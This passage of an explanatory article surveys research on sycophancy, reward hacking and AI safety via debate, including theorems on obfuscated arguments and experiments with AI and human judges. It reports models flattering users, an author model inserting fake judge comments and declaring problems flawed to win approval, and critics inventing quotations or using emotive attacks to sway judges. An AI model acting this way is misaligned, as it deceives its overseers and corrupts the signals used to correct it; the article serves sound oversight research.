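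This doesn't contradict the mechanism. Yang and colleagues also found that, judging by the models' internal activity, the preferred answers in the training data were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones. The models were small, and many of the example answers came from stronger models that had already been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy may have come indirectly from earlier judges' approval.

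One of the study's results suggests that automatic checking may not solve the problem. In the model OLMo 3, scores on a benchmark of agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, during a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which typically come from programs that check answers. The study doesn't explain the increase, but a program that never accepts a wrong calculation doesn't stop a model from flattering users about politics.

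### Whether users want to hear the truth

People seem to reward some sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single sycophantic conversation made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict and repair it. Yet in the study's 2025 preprint, people rated the sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

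In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created several assistants by giving GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the assistant told to put accuracy first answered correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. About 400 people then used the assistants to discuss policies or improve their emails. They rated the accuracy-first assistant less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, so training on those ratings would have favored less reliable assistants.

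But people didn't rate the openly sycophantic assistants above the ordinary model, so they may not want unlimited flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. Participants found the chatbot less useful and enjoyed it less when it was more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard questions to 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

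The ordinary chatbot in the experiment gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet talking to it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the experts surveyed had predicted that it would move them further apart. The slanted advice still contained useful facts, and people seem to have allowed for some of the slant. A rater who allows for flattery in the same way would be harder to exploit, though the experiment tested decisions rather than ratings.

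### Better judges, tools and rewards

Developers could pay evaluators more and give them more time. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct judgement of a story answer and $1.50 for a wrong one, and up to $9 for a correct judgement of a program. The evaluators still accepted many wrong answers. But the researchers didn't vary the pay or the time limit, so the experiment can't show how much either change would help. More time probably would help, since the correct answers to the story questions came from people who read without a time limit.

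Lower error rates slow selection but don't stop it. At a 5% error rate, an author needs about 14 independent tries for an even chance of getting a wrong answer accepted. At 1%, the author needs 69. A better judge also increases the reward for honest work. In the repaired experiment, the model could greatly increase its reward by reading the story and answering correctly, and it did so.

Tools help only as far as evaluators use them well. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run any test, but mostly wrote a few simple ones. Training had rewarded the model for writing programs that passed simple tests. A fuller set of tests would have exposed the programs' errors.

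Developers can also refresh the reward model by collecting new human judgements on the trained model's answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found in experiments that over-optimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that each round brings a smaller improvement than the last. Refreshing corrects the reward model's errors in predicting people's judgements, but if people prefer flattery, the new judgements will favour it again.

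Combining several reward models can make a single model's quirks harder to exploit, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed. The benefit depends on how much the models' errors overlap. If nine models each accept a wrong answer 5% of the time, independently, a majority will accept one about once in 30,000 cases. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will still accept a wrong answer 5% of the time. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that combining reward models reduces over-optimisation without removing it, and that errors can transfer between AI judges from different model families. It also reports that accepting wrong answers generally does more damage in training than rejecting right ones.

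Random audits are another option. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* compared frequent audits with small penalties to rare audits with large ones, keeping the expected penalty the same. Frequent audits improved answer quality, while rare ones barely changed it. Two popular fixes, penalising long answers and combining reward models from different families, left quality lower than it was with no audit. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points when a model agrees with a user's false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. But this requires a program that can recognise such agreement, and they warn that a model might learn to exploit that program's errors too.

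Replacing human raters with an AI judge or a fixed rubric doesn't solve the problem, because a model can learn to exploit either. Most of these remedies make the score more accurately reflect what judges think. When the judges have missed an error, they need a critic to point it out.

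## How an opposing critic is meant to protect a weak judge

A judge who misses an error may still recognise it once someone points it out. A *critic* is an AI model that is rewarded for showing the judge what is wrong with another model's answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems against each other, so that each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

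### The debate game

They called the game *debate*. It has five steps:

1. Two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true things.
5. The winner's reward equals the loser's penalty, which makes the game *zero-sum*.

Debate training is meant to make telling the truth the best way to win. After training, a developer can skip the debate and use the model's initial answer, because the model should already give answers that would survive a debate.

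In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's reply would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the express service. The debate therefore continues until one debater has nothing left to say that might change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels ready to decide sooner.

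The debaters follow one line of argument rather than listing every consideration, and a debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice had answered Bob's suggestion by switching to Hawaii, she would have conceded that Alaska was not the best choice. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

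The claim is plausible because an opponent can often narrow a big lie down to a small one. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The right answer is 6, but Alice says 7. The rules require her to split her total between the two halves of the range, so she claims 4 primes from 1 to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second claim. Alice splits it into 2 primes from 9 to 12 and 1 from 13 to 16, and Bob disputes 9 to 12. She then claims one prime in 9 and 10 and another in 11 and 12. Bob disputes 9 and 10, so Alice has to name the prime. She says it is 9, and the judge only has to notice that 9 = 3 × 3 to see that she is wrong.

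If the total is false, the total for at least one half must be false too, so Alice can never get rid of the lie. Each round halves the range, so 20 rounds are enough for a million numbers. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false total to point to.

### What debate can settle in theory

Irving and colleagues studied an idealised version of the game in which a *polynomial-time* algorithm replaces the human judge. The number of steps such an algorithm takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. Computer scientists use this as a rough definition of feasible computation.

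If one AI system supplies an answer and its supporting evidence, this judge can settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. With two debaters who play perfectly, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger.

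The extra power comes from the opponent. Let H(q, x, y) be the judge's verdict on question q after Alice says x and Bob says y. Alice can be sure of winning if there is an x such that H accepts for every y. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition, and a polynomial number of them is enough to express any problem in PSPACE. One such problem is deciding who can win from a given Go position when the number of turns is limited. A novice can't say which move is best, but can watch two excellent players finish the game and then count the score.

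The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is right about the final small step. Irving and colleagues describe it as an analogy for debates with people, not a guarantee. In their own, much simpler experiment, two agents tried to convince a program that classified images of handwritten digits from only a few pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

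### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes tests of debate with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers added rules to stop them. For example, some debaters made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. *Cross-examination* prevents this by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which doesn't know how the argument continued.

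The researchers found no remedy for the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a fatal error that neither the judge nor an honest opponent can efficiently locate. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. Both can quickly test that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and finding them would take far more computing power than either debater has.

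Alice claims that the number is prime. To support this, she divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, because exactly one of the two primes is below the square root. Bob knows this but can't tell which claim is false, so he has to guess. Alice then divides the range he picks into ten smaller ones, and he guesses again. After six rounds, the chance that Bob has picked the range containing the factor every time is only one in a million. In nearly every debate, the judge checks a small range, finds no factor in it, and declares Alice the winner. The theorem avoids this problem only by assuming that Bob has enough computing power to factor the number.

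Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular argument would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that factors are hard to find. But they also describe a general method that worked on all the physics questions they were studying. The dishonest debater makes many claims, each of which is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. Each claim has to be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. If the answer is wrong and the debater makes ten such claims, whose chances of being true are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 1 in 1,024. Both debaters can then be almost certain that at least one claim is false without knowing which.

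An honest argument can look the same as one with a hidden error. An expert may know an answer from long experience and still need dozens of steps to justify it to a layperson, any of which could be wrong. In both cases one debater says the argument is correct and the other says it has an error somewhere, and a spot check will almost always find a correct step. A judge who trusts such arguments is therefore unsound, but rejecting them all would make the judge badly incomplete.

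### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice becomes the *prover* and Bob the *estimator*:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim under debate is true.
2. Alice breaks the claim into smaller claims.
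3. Bob gives a probability for each of them.
4. Alice picks one whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She then breaks that claim down in turn.
5. After the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. The further Bob's estimate was from the truth, the more Alice gains if she named the direction of his error correctly, and the more she loses if she didn't.

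Alice can also earn smaller rewards along the way by catching inconsistencies between Bob's estimates in successive rounds.

In the large-number example, Bob can now say that each of the ten ranges has a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range without one, where Bob's estimate is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten more, his next estimates are about 1%, so her trick gains her almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, with somewhat more computing power than Alice, Bob can always give probabilities that she can't, on average, tell apart from the truth. But the computing power he needs grows exponentially with the number of claims per step, so each step has to be short.

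The new rules make it harder for an honest Alice to win. Suppose she presents a correct proof whose conclusion depends on all 100 of its steps. A dishonest Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong and give each step a 1% chance of being wrong. His estimates imply that the conclusion is false, but each is only one percentage point from the truth, so Alice gains little by disputing any of them.

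The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only arguments that are *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each of its claims is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. The 100-step proof has ρ = 100. Suppose Alice claims a drug works because two-thirds of published studies support it, and everyone agrees to go by the majority. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ = 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing.

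Only completeness depends on stability, so if Alice is lying, Bob can win on average even when her argument is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, where one wrong step matters, and use prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. An early version of their paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

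The theorem also applies only on average over many questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol that works on every question with a sufficiently stable argument. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion depends too delicately on them, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, and the debate continues with that one.

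If Alice says that two-thirds of papers support her when at most half do, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support don't support her, so a random pick has at least a 25% chance of finding one. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, one mistake would reverse the majority and Bob might have to check all 50, so the rules don't allow such an argument. With three layers of arguments like the two-thirds example, one debate catches a lie at least one time in 64, and running 200 debates catches it about 96% of the time. If each step had 99 claims, a three-layer argument would have 970,299 claims at the bottom to check individually.

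Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it has access only to people's judgements and not to how people reach them. This limit applies to human judges because nobody can inspect the rules behind a person's judgement the way they can read a proof kernel's code.

Proving that honesty is the best strategy doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained prover-estimator debaters on reading-comprehension questions. The debaters exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative exchanges instead of learning to reason truthfully. Guan and Hou argue that the cause was a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way training works, not just model size. Their model had only about a billion parameters and may have been too weak to break arguments down properly, so this is hard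 to establish. But the theory alone doesn't show that larger models would do better.

### How little the judge has to read

Human time is limited, so it also matters how much of a debate the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) a judge must inspect to be certain of reaching the right verdict.

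Their method is another form of cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob named, then looks up Alice's result for that step and the two values it came from. Naming one step out of a million takes about 20 bits, and checking it takes 3 more. If the calculation doubles in length, the judge has to read only one more bit. They proved that for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the size of the input. For an input of a million bits, that is around 20 bits.

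The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the wrong step, and judges who read bits rather than paragraphs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited power as an open problem, so obfuscated arguments could still mislead the judge. The efficiency is also risky if the judge is fallible, because when the whole verdict depends on one small check, a mistake in that check decides the debate.

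### When the last step is a value judgement

In Irving and colleagues' example, the last step is to check whether 9 is prime. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether the town should close its clinic. Alice says that closing it will save money and that patients can go elsewhere. Bob points out that a dialysis patient would have to travel two hours to the next clinic, and Alice can't dispute this. The judge must then decide whether the savings justify making her travel that far.

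The debate has helped the panel by replacing a vague question about the budget with a specific one, but no calculation will answer the specific question. Alice can say the plan gives the woman the same treatment with a longer journey, while Bob can say it takes away the treatment she has near home. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, wording alone changed the answers of at least half of the people.

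The theorems treat the judge as an *oracle* that correctly answers each small question. But if the judge's answer depends on how a question is worded, a debater can control the verdict by choosing the wording. Bob can respond by showing the judge the other wording, which may expose a contradiction but won't show which answer is wrong. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that asking people to consider other descriptions of a case didn't make them less susceptible to its wording.

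Taking the majority vote of several judges doesn't help if they share a bias, and combined reward models have the same problem. A trained debater can also learn to steer debates towards questions where the bias favours it.

Stability limits the damage when each small claim has a low chance of being wrong, but it doesn't solve this problem, because a judge with a systematic bias may be wrong about a certain kind of claim every time. In the drug example, a judge who always trusts studies paid for by the manufacturer could misjudge a quarter of the supporting studies at once, which is enough to reverse the conclusion.

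So the theorems, as they stand, don't apply to such cases. At best, they ensure that the outcome follows from the judge's answers to small questions, including wrong answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this gap. In their 2025 paper, they call for protocols that reduce systematic human error, and in their 2026 paper, they list questions about human values among the problems still to solve. Debate can still be useful in disputes about values that depend partly on facts, as the dispute about the clinic did until the last step.

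### Training an author against a critic

The most direct test of whether a critic protects a weak judge during training comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that did not change during training and solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it.

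In the baseline, the model acted as the author and wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic, reading the solution and writing a short critique for the judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. The author's reward, r, was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. If six verdicts favoured the author, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Neither reward depended on the answer key, which the researchers used to measure how often the author was right and, for comparison, to train another model with rewards based on the key.

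| Source of the author's reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers. The gain is only about two percentage points, measured over three baseline runs and four debate runs. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they warn that this is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

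Accuracy after the peak matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training. The baseline's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is the over-optimisation described earlier. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak.

The researchers also measured the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In the baseline, this correlation fell steadily as the author learned to exploit the judge, but with a critic it stayed stable for much longer. Training with a critic was slower, partly because only half of each batch went to improving solutions.

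The baseline author learned crude tricks, such as inserting comments that looked as if they came from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the author no longer impersonated anyone, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic often pointed out steps that the author really had skipped.

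Two simpler remedies made things worse. When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions and asked for the better one, as raters do in RLHF, the author learned to exploit the judge even faster than in the baseline. Requiring short numbered steps, which should have made solutions easier to check, lowered peak accuracy and led to a sharper decline afterwards. In early experiments, critics that didn't learn alongside the author did no better than the baseline. But in experiments the paper cites, Gould and colleagues (2026) selected the best of several candidate critiques instead of training the critic. They found that adding a critic raised accuracy but optimising it added little.

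### Critics that exploit the judge

The good result depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because length tended to sway the judge. Kenton and colleagues set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for exceeding them. They think training with debate probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters.

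This is a serious weakness for a method meant to protect the judge. The researchers noticed the problem because they had an answer key and the critic's trick was easy to recognise. A subtler trick might not involve length. The 150-word limit may also leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error to a weak judge.

The critic has a reason to mislead because it gets as much reward for persuading the judge to reject a correct solution as for exposing a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues instructed most of their critics to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training the critic often did so, but later it rarely conceded and instead quibbled over ambiguities in the problems, such as whether a number had to be real. These objections rarely persuaded the judge in a majority of its eight verdicts, so they did limited harm with the standard judge.

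The judge did worse when the researchers weakened it by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations, claimed that the author had misread the problem, and used capital letters for emphasis, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the author reply raised accuracy to nearly what the standard judge had achieved with a single critique, but the author's replies also relied on capitals and accusations.

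Training a critic to be honest is difficult, even with an answer key. In another experiment, a critic was rewarded for convincing the judge that correct solutions were correct and incorrect ones were incorrect, but it learned to do this only slowly. The same model learned to classify solutions reasonably well, so lack of knowledge wasn't the main obstacle. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent, or too hard to change, for the critic to learn from them.

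Kenton and colleagues compare their findings with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained an author and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. The author's accuracy also rose in that study, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. It condemned correct solutions in harsh, emotive language. When it had two turns, it agreed with the author in the first and attacked in the second, when the author could no longer reply. As a result, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

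The author may have kept improving because reinforcement learning depends on how answers score relative to one another. If a critic lowers the scores of right and wrong answers equally, the right ones can still score higher. But a judge swayed in this way would be useless for deciding which answers to accept after training. The two studies are also hard to compare directly because Wells and colleagues' model had nearly mastered its problems before training began, and they had to handicap it by limiting how long it could reason.

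### When a weak judge benefits from a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied judges without training any models. A stronger model solved programming or logic puzzles and argued for its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In *consultancy*, the judge saw arguments only from the model that had written the answer. In *debate*, the judge also saw arguments from a critic, which was free to agree with the answer.

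Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models. Each judge's score was the average of its accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 percentage points, though for one pair the gain shrank from 14 to 7 points with simpler instructions for the judge. Most of the improvement came from better recognition of wrong answers, which is more valuable for training than better recognition of correct ones. In these pairs, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy.

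The other two pairs showed no benefit. Their critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they had little useful information to add. The judges also checked answers themselves less often. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict as judge, it had verified the answer itself 67% to 82% of the time in consultancy, but only 16% to 31% of the time with a critic. It mostly summarised what each side had said. Judges in the three successful pairs tested the critic's objection, for instance by working through an input on which a program was supposed to fail.

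A critic can therefore make a judge less careful. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking beforehand whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. This rule is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs. The two conditions also always held or failed together, so we can't tell from this study which matters more. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added mathematics problems and reported that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of capability.

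Further exchanges between author and critic made almost no difference to the verdicts. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that letting the author reply didn't help their standard judge. Only the handicapped judge gained from a reply. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant that argued for its own answer still gave worse results than debate, so the benefit of debate there seems to come from an independent check rather than from more argument.

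The judges in these training and weak-judge experiments were AI models, and every problem had an answer key. A counterexample to a program gives even a weak judge something definite to test. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or flattering arguments when the question is subjective. Researchers would also find it harder to notice a critic exploiting the judge without an answer key to check the verdicts against.

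## How accurate human judges are when AI systems argue before them

Researchers have been testing debate on human judges since 2022. In a typical experiment, a person has to choose between two answers to a factual question without knowing enough to be sure. The person decides after a debate or, for comparison, after a consultancy with a single adviser. The adviser normally argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right half the time.

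### Debates about a hidden text

Early results were discouraging. Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people hard multiple-choice questions about long passages that they had not read in full. People who also saw an argument for the right answer and an argument for a wrong one did no better than people who saw no arguments. Adding counterarguments in a second experiment didn't help. People wrote the arguments, although Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* credits them to language models.

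Michael and colleagues (2023) got better results with longer debates. Their debaters, who were also people, could read the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters on similar questions. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw no arguments. According to Quanta Magazine, AI judges also improved, from 54% without a debate to 76% when the researchers had trained the debaters to be persuasive.

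Judges in that study became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. This is surprising, because a single AI can talk people into a conspiracy theory about as easily as out of one. When two AI systems argue, greater persuasiveness seems to help the honest side more. One likely reason is that the story contains more passages that support the right answer, so the honest debater has more to quote.

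The debaters also gave judges information they couldn't have got otherwise. The benefit is less reliable when there is no text that only the debaters can see. In a 2024 study with AI judges, Kenton and colleagues found that debaters with no extra information did not consistently make the judge more accurate than when it answered without a debate.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject people tend to have stronger feelings about than the plot of an unfamiliar story. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them to judge whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block germs in the air less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played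 either both debaters or the single adviser. It could cite reference sources, and judges could ask it questions over three rounds.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 63% to 56% among mainstream judges but rose from 59% to 64% among sceptical ones. Rahman and colleagues describe debate as most helpful to mainstream judges, but this is because consultancy lowered their accuracy, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

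When an adviser with no opponent argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge gave it up in about half of 140 sessions. When the adviser argued against a wrong answer, the judge switched in 75% of 83 sessions. Judges were therefore more likely to give up wrong answers than correct ones, but a judge who abandons half of their correct answers under pressure isn't much use. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 23% of consultancies, where the adviser is unopposed, and in only 9% of debates.

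Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. The researchers measured this with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability someone gives and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates. After consultancies they scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had always said 50%.

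The AI debaters mostly cited conflicting evidence and questioned each other's reasoning. They rarely tried to build rapport, evoke empathy or tell stories, so we can learn little from the experiment about debaters that have learned to use emotion. The study also covered claims about climate change, but only AI judges assessed them.

### Help that stops short of debate

Comparing debate with consultancy favors debate, because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and a real model isn't wrong that often. A tougher comparison is *open consultancy*, in which the model argues for whichever answer it thinks is right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) used open consultancy in *Confirmation Bias* to test simpler ways of helping human judges.

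In the main experiment, 106 freelancers in Britain answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its answer. That half got 73% right and the others got 74%, while copying GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%.

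Researching the question made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many looked for evidence against the answer, found none and took that as a reason to believe it. One participant wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", so the AI had to be correct. The suggested questions contributed to this. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of these questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

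Recchia and colleagues had also run a smaller test of something closer to debate. They asked 192 people to answer questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, and showed half of them one argument for each answer. People who saw the arguments got 73% right and the others got 69%, while the model alone got 75%. Neither debater could reply to the other, so this was a limited form of debate, similar to the format that had failed in 2022.

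Recchia and colleagues also offer a less flattering explanation of an influential 2022 result from Bowman and colleagues, who found that people working with a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either did alone. When Recchia and colleagues reexamined the conversations about factual knowledge, they found that those leading to a right answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 turns from the person compared with 5.6. People did best when they didn't talk to the model at all. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest. People can score well this way, but they won't catch any mistakes by the model that they couldn't have spotted alone.

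These results don't show that longer debates would fail. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any such method beat open consultancy. Debate has mainly beaten a much weaker alternative, in which researchers forced the adviser to be wrong half the time.

### An opponent helps on average

Two larger experiments appeared in October 2026. The first, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested people on ten areas of science and technology that most of them knew little about. One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true answer was that the government banned them, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then lost interest. Someone who believes that nobody has built a reliable supersonic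 aircraft will tend to pick the false answer. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief of this kind.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of two answers, in three turns of at most 100 words. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading the debate to 57.6% after, a statistically significant increase. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, though judges became more confident.

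The increase overstates the judges' improvement. There were only two possible answers and the judges started well below 50%, so they would have gained almost nine points just by guessing. The study's 507 judgements are also split across five conditions, and the percentages for this one correspond to only about 92 people. The margin of error on the final 57.6% is therefore roughly ten points either way, a range that includes 50%. The nine-point lead over consultancy could also be due to chance.

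A further test gives the result slight support. Another group of judges read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that judges had corrected their general belief and not just one answer. But the 58.4% isn't statistically distinguishable from a coin toss either.

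The judges' confidence was more informative. Of all the judges who had read a debate about their question, including those who would later discuss it in groups, 61% were right. Of those who said they were at least 85% confident, 75% were right. A developer could therefore get a more accurate training signal by keeping only the confident verdicts, but would have to discard almost three-quarters of all the verdicts.

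### Rhetoric still works against an opponent

The other October experiment tested whether a debater can gain from rhetoric when an opponent argues back. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent person readers of the story had most suspected. Both had to keep to the facts of the story.

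The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches in one of four ways: they made the argument longer, filled it with technical jargon, added logical fallacies, or changed where facts appeared so that an early impression would influence how judges took the rest. They rewrote the speeches of the debater who was right in some debates and of the one who was wrong in others, producing 68 debates, including four unaltered ones. Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit.

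On average, the rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 14 points. This shift is measured from a neutral starting point, so moving the rhetoric from one side to the other would shift verdicts by about 17 points. The estimates for single devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. Far fewer people had judged each device, so none of these estimates was statistically significant alone, and we can't tell which devices produced the overall effect.

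Liu and colleagues had also screened the debates before showing them to people. Six AI models judged each altered debate, and the researchers regenerated it unless at least one model moved towards the side with the rhetoric and none moved away. So 8.6 points is the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on an AI model, not of jargon or padding in general. This matters less if the worry is what models learn in training, since training also keeps whatever has worked on a judge. But the researchers told the debaters to use rhetoric, so the study doesn't show how often a trained model would discover the same devices.

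The longer arguments contained an extra supporting reason, so not all the changes were purely rhetorical. A judge who found that reason convincing may not have made a mistake.

A more serious problem is that the opponent couldn't answer the rhetoric. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, including the rebuttal. An opponent who had seen the new speech could have pointed out the fallacy or translated the jargon. The experiment therefore shows that the mere presence of an opposing argument doesn't cancel the effect of rhetoric, but not how much an alert opponent could have done.

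Of the participants who later identified which side had used the rhetoric, 48% had chosen that side, compared with 63% of the others. Recognising the rhetoric may have helped them resist it, but the researchers asked about it only after the verdict, and people may be more likely to call a speech manipulative when they have just rejected it.

Speaking order appeared to have a larger effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful debater, who accused the real culprit, spoke first, and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. But the order was fixed for each story. The truthful debater spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the two in which that debater spoke first may just have been easier to solve.

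### How the two October results fit together

| Study | Questions | Who argued | Who judged | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues (2022) | Reading comprehension | People | People who had not read the full passage | About the same | About the same |
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | Reading comprehension | People who could read the story | People who could not | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
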